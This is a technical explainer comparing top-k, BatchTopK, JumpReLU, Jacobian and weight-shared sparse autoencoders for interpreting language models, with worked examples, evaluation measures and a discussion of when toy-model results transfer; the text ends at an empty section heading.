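# Top-k, Jacobian and weight-shared sparse autoencoders: how they compare, and when results from toy models carry over

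## What sparse autoencoders do and how they are judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal terms. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage in 2022 and 2023, when researchers tried to explain single neurons. Researchers then trained SAEs on small language models in late 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4.

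Researchers have since introduced more SAE designs. A top-k SAE keeps a fixed number of units active on each input. A Jacobian SAE is a pair of top-k SAEs on either side of one layer, trained with a penalty on how strongly the units before the layer affect the units after it. Weight-shared SAEs reuse the same weights in more than one place, for example at several layers. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) compared examples of all three, mainly in a language model several hundred times smaller than GPT-2 Small, which is itself tiny by present standards. The value of such a comparison depends on how researchers score an SAE and on whether scores from so small a model also hold in a larger one.

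### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the intermediate steps, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep one such vector for each token, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. A feedforward layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers between the two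 multiplications, after the nonlinear function, are the layer's neurons. One attention layer and one feedforward layer make up a transformer block.

Before each of these layers comes LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so that the numbers stay in a steady range. Fillingham's team write the feedforward half of a block as

$$\mathrm{FFBlock}(x) = x + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

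where $x$ is the residual stream, LN is LayerNorm and FF is the feedforward layer. The bare $x$ on the right is the skip connection, which carries the old contents forward unchanged. Every entry of $x$ influences the mean and the standard deviation, so a nudge to one entry shifts all of them after LayerNorm. That will matter for Jacobian SAEs.

The skip connection matters for weight sharing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction written into the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. If researchers train a separate SAE at every layer, each one may relearn the same direction.

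### Why neurons are hard to read

Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that each one has its own direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most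 important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

When the arrows for two features are not perpendicular, a readout of one also picks up a little of the other whenever it is present. This is called interference. Rare features are seldom present together, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, can remove much of the small stray signal that remains. Shi and colleagues give the simplest case, two features stored in a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it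 as the features become rarer. Spaces with many dimensions also have room for many features with little overlap, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, including some in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. They concluded that it was better to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

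### The original SAE

If an activation vector really is a sum of a few feature directions, one can look for a large set of directions from which a few always suffice to rebuild the vector. Mathematicians know this as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap way to do it at scale. The version of Bricken and colleagues computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

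Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ has $m$ entries, usually many more than $d$, and each entry is the strength of one latent, which is a unit of the SAE. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction that turns latent $i$ on, and entry $i$ of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ sets how easily it turns on. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, before encoding and adds it back after decoding. The word "feature" refers to something in the network under study, and whether a latent matches a feature is always an open question.

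Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the sum of squared differences between the vector and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same loss and fixes the length of every dictionary direction at one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to match, without making $z$ any sparser.

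The L1 penalty depends on how strongly a latent is active, not just on whether it is active, so it lowers the values of latents that should be active as well as those that shouldn't. Shu and colleagues call this shrinkage bias. Top-k SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest latents.

The original design worked well enough on the neurons of a one-layer transformer to start a research programme. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, using 8 billion activation vectors. One of them then rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could form no hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and they considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

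### The usual measures

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. A lower L0 means a sparser description, but researchers can't tell from L0 whether that sparsity level suits the data. They can make L0 as low as they like if they accept worse reconstructions.

Reconstruction error is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, often divided by the total variance of the activations to give a fraction. It is a flawed measure because it weights directions by their size, regardless of their effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained on reconstruction used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

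A more direct test is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Many papers convert the rise into a percentage, "loss recovered", by comparing it with the rise from deleting the activations. Reconstructions from the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79%, meaning that they raised the loss by 21% as much as setting the whole layer to zero did. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Percentages from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers delete activations by setting them to zero and others by setting them to their mean.

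Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after a change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability from the altered model. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. If the original model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the altered one gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. Loss depends only on the token that came next, so gains on some tokens can offset harm on others and leave the average where it was. KL divergence counts both as changes.

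Researchers mostly use automated scores to assess what latents mean, since none of the figures above measures this. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted, a language model reads passages where a latent is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A good score shows that the description fits the inputs, but not whether the network uses the latent's direction.

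### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can make an SAE's latents harder to interpret. It happens when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as replacing a latent for mathematics with one for algebra and another for geometry. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Splitting is not necessarily harmful, since people can still recognise the narrower latents, but it means the number of latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary.

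Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define it as the failure of a seemingly clear latent to fire in some cases where it should, because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, the word "short" should activate two latents, "starts with S" and "short". Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. Using both latents gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal between them reconstructs exactly the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the L1 penalty to about 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1.

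The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Deleting the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect once they had removed its "starts with S" component. Anyone using the S latent as a detector would have missed such cases, and its typical examples would not have revealed the problem. Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all.

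### From latents to circuits

Even when the SAEs before and after a feedforward layer both have readable latents, explaining what the layer does requires knowing which latents before it produce which latents after it. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 active latents on each side. Any of the 32 inputs may affect any of the 32 outputs, which allows 1,024 connections for a single token, and the next token may involve other latents. With about 32,000 latents in each dictionary, a typical size, there are roughly a billion possible pairs. The loss above scores each SAE separately, so it does not penalise having many connections between them.

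An edge is a connection from a latent in an earlier SAE to a latent in a later one. A circuit is a set of latents and edges that together carry out a recognisable part of the model's computation. Interaction sparsity is how few edges one needs to keep to preserve the model's behaviour.

Fillingham and colleagues argue that training SAEs separately makes circuits look larger than they are. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for words beginning with upper-case L and lower-case l. If an SAE at an earlier layer had a single latent for both, a feature that merely passed along the residual stream would appear as two edges because the SAEs divided it differently. Absorption can add edges in the same way. The argument is plausible, but we don't know the true connections in a real model, so we can't count the false ones.

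Circuits of latents can still be compact. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But the circuit also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as extra nodes, and the model broke down badly when the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream. A small set of interpretable latents can therefore depend on a remainder that is not interpretable. Fillingham and colleagues therefore judge edges by their effect on the model's behaviour. They cut the weakest edges first, track the KL divergence from the unmodified model, and summarise the resulting curve as one number, the SCALAR score.

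### Two kinds of toy model

Researchers use "toy model" for two different things. In the first, the researcher invents some features, gives each a direction, decides how often each is present, and adds up the directions to make synthetic activations, without using a language model. Chanin and colleagues did this with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed absorption. Because the researcher knows the true features in this setup, they can tell when a latent is wrong.

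The weakness is that the answer holds for the invented data and may not hold for a real model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what real networks have and the superposition model lacks: normalisation, attention that routes information, and task-dependent losses. SAEs are also sensitive to how often features occur and which ones occur together, and nobody knows either for a real model. Bricken and colleagues noted that the earlier toy work had not adequately studied highly correlated features with similar effects on the output, which they suspect cause feature splitting. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own networks, which they trained on artificial features.

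The other kind of toy model is a very small but real transformer. The one in *SCALAR* has 216,000 parameters, four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It reads text one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 128, and was trained on a small collection of Shakespeare. It has attention, a residual stream and an ordinary next-token loss, so researchers can cut its edges and measure the damage, but its true features are not known. It also lacks most of what makes large models hard to interpret, since GPT-2 Small has more than 500 times as many parameters and was trained on far more varied text. Its architecture differs slightly too, because Fillingham and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a simpler function that acts on each entry separately, to keep the Jacobian penalty practical to compute.

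Small transformers trained on board games fall between the two. The network is real, and part of the ground truth is known because the rules determine where every piece stands. Shi and colleagues report that, in chess models studied by Karvonen and colleagues, the best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their latents. Simple classifiers trained directly on the same activations scored 0.98, so the latents missed some of what the network represented about the board.

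## How top-k sparse autoencoders work

The top-k rule, which replaces the L1 penalty, is older than SAEs for language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced it in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* for images of handwritten digits and toys. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4's residual stream.

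### Encoder, decoder and loss

The version of Gao and colleagues computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Multiplying by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives one number per latent, its pre-activation. TopK leaves the $k$ largest pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same as in the original SAE. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, because the encoder already enforces sparsity.

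The encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is missing here. Gao and colleagues found that leaving it out did not change the final error but made training slightly slower. Fillingham and colleagues keep the bias and apply a ReLU before the top-k step. The ReLU matters only when fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, in which case fewer than $k$ latents are active. This is rare at sensible values of $k$.

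### One input by hand

Suppose an SAE has four latents and $k = 2$, and an input gives pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4. The top-k step turns these into 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0. If $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix, the reconstruction is $3.0\,d_1 + 1.2\,d_2 + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$.

Training then adjusts the weights along the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. For the two latents that remain active, the gradients for the decoder direction $d_i$ and the encoder row $w_i$ are

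$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\big[d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big]\,(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}).$$

Both gradients are zero for the third and fourth latents. Their $z_i$ is zero, so changing their decoder directions does not change the reconstruction. Slightly changing their encoder rows has no effect either, because a pre-activation of 0.91 would still rank third.

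This can leave out a latent that would reduce the error. Suppose that $k = 2$, that $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and that $x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ equals $3.0\,d_1 + 1.2\,d_2 + 0.9\,d_3$. The reconstruction misses $0.9\,d_3$, so the squared error is 0.81. The third latent could remove all of that error, but it gets no gradient. Instead, training turns $d_1$ and $d_2$ slightly towards $d_3$. The third latent's weights change only on inputs where it ranks in the top two.

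### What the rule removes

The same input shows how an L1 penalty shrinks the latents it keeps. With perpendicular directions of length one, each latent can be treated separately. For a latent of true strength $s$ and a penalty weight $\alpha$, the best value is the $z$ that minimises $(s - z)^2 + \alpha z$, which is $z = s - \alpha/2$, or zero if that is negative. Switching off the third latent requires $\alpha$ to be at least 1.8. At 1.8, the first two latents shrink from 3.0 and 1.2 to 2.1 and 0.3, and the squared error is 2.43, three times the error of top-k with the same two latents.

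Real dictionary directions are not perpendicular, so Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the active latents' values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the best values were on average higher than the encoder's. In top-k SAEs, they were not systematically higher or lower, and they were closer to the encoder's values.

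Top-k also removes the need to tune the penalty weight. A researcher who wants an L0 of 32 with an L1 penalty has to train several SAEs and see which comes closest. Gao and colleagues tried five penalty weights and four learning rates for their L1 baseline on GPT-2 Small. With top-k, the researcher sets $k = 32$. This makes it easier to compare SAEs at equal sparsity, where Gao and colleagues report better reconstructions with top-k than with L1. The researcher still has to choose $k$, and a poor choice can damage the latents.

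### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

A latent outside the top $k$ gets no gradient, so one that is never selected never improves. Researchers call it a dead latent. Makhzani and Frey described how this happens when $k$ is small. Early in training, a few units are selected for whole groups of inputs. Those units keep being selected and improving, while the others don't change. Their remedy was to start with a large $k$ and lower it steadily over the first half of training, for example from 100 to 15, so that every unit had a chance to be selected.

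Dead latents are a bigger problem in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. L1 SAEs also have dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

Gao and colleagues take two precautions. They start each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents a gradient. It works as follows:

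1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the ordinary reconstruction leaves, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the dead latents only, pick the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations, typically 512.
4. Use those latents to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
5. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$ to the loss.

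AuxK thus trains the dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. If a dead latent becomes useful enough, its pre-activation reaches the ordinary top $k$ and it is live again. AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute, because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already computed. With both precautions, 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were still dead, or about 1.1 million.

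The 10-million-token rule doesn't distinguish a useless latent from one that represents a very rare feature. A latent that correctly fires once in 20 million tokens will count as dead for much of training, and AuxK will keep pushing it to reconstruct other errors.

AuxK doesn't always revive every dead latent. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies top-k SAEs to a weather-forecasting network, using the same kind of auxiliary loss. It reports that SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them.

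### Latents that fire very often

Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on a large share of all tokens. An L1 penalty increases the loss every time a latent fires. Top-k has no such penalty, and an active latent only takes up one of the $k$ places, so a latent that slightly improves many reconstructions can stay active much of the time.

In June 2024 the interpretability team at Anthropic compared several designs in what it described as preliminary experiments. It counted the latents that were active on more than 1% of tokens:

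| SAE | L0 | Latents active on more than 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 |
| Top-k, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 |
| L1 penalty | 38 | 13 |

A gated SAE determines which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. The top-k SAE with $k = 20$ had more latents that activated frequently than the gated or L1 SAE, even though it had fewer latents active per token.

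Some frequent latents are interpretable. In every SAE that Gao and colleagues examined on GPT-2 Small, the two most frequent latents tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens, mostly late in the text, and the other on about 35%, mostly early. Frequent latents are more of a problem at higher $k$. Anthropic's team found dozens of latents in a $k = 100$ run that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suggest this happens because, as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions (768 in GPT-2 Small), an SAE can reconstruct activations well by using the same $k$ directions, those along which activations vary most, on nearly every token. They found many frequent latents at $k = 512$.

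### Letting the number of latents vary

Top-k assigns the same number of latents to every token, regardless of how much information the token's activation vector holds. Gao and colleagues thought it would probably be better to fix only the average number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did that in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which inputs they come from.

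The input in the worked example has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4. If it is batched with a second input that has 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, BatchTopK with $k = 2$ keeps the four largest of the eight values: 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The first input gets three latents and the second gets one, so the average is still two. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimisation. Top-k in effect sets a separate penalty on extra latents for each input, whereas BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch.

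During training, the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward for anyone studying a single sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold: the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. A latent is active if its pre-activation exceeds this threshold. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. The inputs with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

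JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced them, and latent $i$ takes the value

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is its pre-activation. The jump at the threshold is what avoids shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an ordinary ReLU uses a single number both to decide whether a latent fires and as the zero point for its strength. In the worked example, a bias of −1.0 before a ReLU would silence the third latent, but it would also cut the first two to 2.0 and 0.2. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.0 silences the third and leaves the others at 3.0 and 1.2.

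The loss for a JumpReLU SAE is the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. This makes the thresholds hard to train. On any single input, moving a threshold slightly almost never changes which latents are active, so the gradient is zero. But the *average* loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a few inputs always have pre-activations close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient:

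$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, a_i = \theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error that dropping latent $i$ adds on inputs where it is right at its threshold. The second, $\lambda$, is the penalty that dropping it removes. The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such inputs are. The threshold settles where the two terms are equal. In practice, training estimates this gradient from inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

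With JumpReLU, L0 again depends on a penalty weight the researcher has to tune. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest penalising the distance from a target L0 instead, but L0 can still miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this penalty with random noise added to the pre-activations. With a target of 256, L0 was 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and 30% above the target at another. Top-k and BatchTopK stayed at their set levels.

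All three rules keep only the pre-activations that exceed a threshold, as Gao and colleagues point out for top-k. Top-k sets a new threshold for each input, which in the worked example could be any number between 0.9 and 1.2. After training, BatchTopK uses one threshold for all inputs and latents, and JumpReLU uses one per latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *VFUSE* (2026), which is about proteins, use BatchTopK. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use JumpReLU.

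### Why Jacobian and staircase SAEs build on top-k

Top-k allows only $k$ active latents on each side of a feedforward layer, so at most $k \times k$ connections between latents can be non-zero on a given token. This makes Jacobian SAEs practical to train. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and dictionaries of typical size, the full table of connections that Farnik and colleagues penalise would have about a trillion entries, but with $k = 32$ only about a million of them can be non-zero. Top-k also needs no sparsity penalty on the latents, so they only have to tune the weight of the penalty on connections.

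BatchTopK would remove the fixed limit on the number of possible edges per token. A token with 80 active latents on each side has 6,400 possible edges, compared with 1,024 at $k = 32$. The limit also depends on the feedforward layer treating each token separately. With an attention layer between the two SAEs, latents at earlier tokens can also affect the current token, and each earlier token adds up to $k \times k$ more edges.

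Fillingham and colleagues note that the staircase design works with any kind of SAE, but they use top-k in their main experiments. A staircase SAE's dictionary and its number of possible edges grow from layer to layer, but the number of active latents doesn't, because old and new latents share the same $k$ places. So if a staircase SAE and an ordinary one have the same $k$, a difference in their edges can't come from one having a higher limit on active latents.

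## How Jacobian sparse autoencoders work

Top-k limits the number of connections between two SAEs, but its loss does not encourage fewer connections than that limit. Farnik and colleagues add a loss term that does encourage fewer. They train two SAEs together, one on a feedforward layer's inputs and the other on its outputs, so that each can adapt to the other.

### The function between the two SAEs

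Let $f$ be the feedforward layer, $x$ its input and $y = f(x)$ its output. The input SAE represents $x$ with latents $z^{\mathrm{in}}$, and the output SAE represents $y$ with latents $z^{\mathrm{out}}$. The function from one set of latents to the other is

$$f_s = e_{\mathrm{out}} \circ f \circ d_{\mathrm{in}} \circ \mathrm{TopK},$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right comes first. After the TopK step, the input SAE's decoder $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ turns the latents into an activation vector, the layer processes that vector, and the output SAE's encoder $e_{\mathrm{out}}$ turns the result into output latents.

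The TopK step doesn't change the values of $z^{\mathrm{in}}$, which already has only $k$ non-zero entries, but it does change the derivatives. If an input latent outside the top $k$ changes slightly, TopK still sets it to zero, so the change has no effect on any output latent.

The Jacobian of $f_s$ is the table of all its derivatives:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{\mathrm{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\mathrm{in}}_j}.$$

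If $J_{ij}$ is 0.4, raising input latent $j$ by 0.1 raises output latent $i$ by about 0.04. Each entry is therefore the strength of one edge on one token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| .$$

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty like the original SAE's, but on edges instead of latents. Dividing by $k^2$ turns the sum into an average over the entries that can be non-zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that average in the loss. With $\lambda = 0$, training produces two ordinary top-k SAEs.

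Farnik and colleagues first computed $y$ from the input SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This made training unstable, because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did, and early in training the input SAE's reconstructions were meaningless. They switched to $y = f(x)$, the layer's real output, so each SAE learns from the model's own activations.

One of the strongest edges found in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, connects an input latent and an output latent that both fire on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". In one passage, the Jacobian entry reached 0.40, the input latent 19.4 and the output latent 6.2. This edge is easy to interpret because both latents have the same meaning. The Jacobian SAE paper describes interpreting such pairs in general as a subtle problem and leaves it to later work.

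### Computing the Jacobian

Top-k reduces the Jacobian for a batch of 1,000 tokens from about a trillion entries to about a million, one for each pair of active latents on each token.

For the kind of feedforward layer in GPT-2, one can work out these entries by hand. The layer computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(h) + b_2, \qquad h = W_1 x + b_1,$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. By the chain rule, a small change in input latent $j$ has the following effects:

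1. The reconstructed input moves along the latent's decoder direction.
2. Multiplying by $W_1$ gives the change in each neuron's input.
3. Multiplying by the slope $\phi'(h)$ gives the change in each neuron's output.
4. Multiplying by $W_2$ gives the change in the layer's output.
5. The encoder row of output latent $i$ converts this into a change in that latent.

For all the active latents together, this gives

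$$J^{\mathrm{active}} = \big(W^{\mathrm{out}}_{\mathrm{enc}} W_2\big)\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\;\big(W_1 W^{\mathrm{in}}_{\mathrm{dec}}\big),$$

with only the $k$ active rows of the output encoder and the $k$ active columns of the input decoder. If the layer has $n$ neurons, the left factor is $k \times n$ and the right factor is $n \times k$. The middle factor is diagonal, so it only rescales each neuron's contribution. The whole calculation takes three matrix multiplications and a few operations on single entries, whereas automatic differentiation would need $k$ backward passes.

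For a given pair of latents, only the slopes $\phi'(h)$ change from token to token. The strength of the edge between them therefore varies with context, but often only slightly. In one layer of Pythia-70M, the median pair had an average strength of 0.0087, and the median standard deviation across tokens was 0.0018. For most pairs, these figures are based on few observations, since the median pair was active together only three times in 10,000 documents.

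Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs each for Jacobian SAE pairs and single ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70M, with 100 million tokens per run. A pair took 72 minutes on average and an ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term adds only about 9% to the training time.

### A worked example

Suppose $k = 2$ and the two active input latents have perpendicular unit decoder directions $p$ and $q$, with strengths 1.2 and 3.0. Suppose also that the layer passes both directions through unchanged, so $y = 1.2\,p + 3.0\,q$.

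An output SAE whose two active encoder rows are $p$ and $q$ has latents of 1.2 and 3.0. Each output latent depends on one input latent, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| = 2.$$

Now rotate the encoder rows by 45 degrees, to $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(q-p)/\sqrt{2}$. The output latents become 2.97 and 1.27. If the decoder directions rotate too, the reconstruction is still perfect, and exactly two latents are still active. But each output latent now depends on both inputs:

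$$J = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.83.$$

Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error on this input, and only the Jacobian penalty favours the aligned one. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the sum is $2(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$. Even a rotation of 5 degrees raises it from 2 to 2.17, so the penalty discourages small misalignments during training. A penalty on the squares of the entries would not do this, because the squares add up to 2 at every angle.

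The same arithmetic shows how the penalty could mislead. Suppose the layer itself rotates its inputs by 45 degrees, and that $p$ and $q$ are the features the rest of the network uses. An output SAE with the true features has a penalty of 2.83, while one that undoes the rotation, and so copies the input latents, has a penalty of 2. The reconstruction loss discourages this copying when $p$ or $q$ often appears alone in the output, because the copied dictionary then needs two latents where the true one needs one. With a large enough $\lambda$, the penalty could still outweigh that loss and hide the fact that the layer combines features.

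Researchers choose $\lambda$ by trying several values. Farnik and colleagues settled on about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for the smaller models. At these values, the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. As $\lambda$ rose, nearly all the degradation was in the output SAE, and they could not explain why.

Fillingham and colleagues tried 12 non-zero values of $\lambda$ in each layer of their very small transformer, and the best ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0033. Their penalty is not divided by $k^2$, which makes these values look far smaller than $\lambda$ in the loss above. At $k = 32$, a $\lambda$ of 1 in that loss also gives each entry a weight of about 0.001.

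### Lowering the penalty by rescaling

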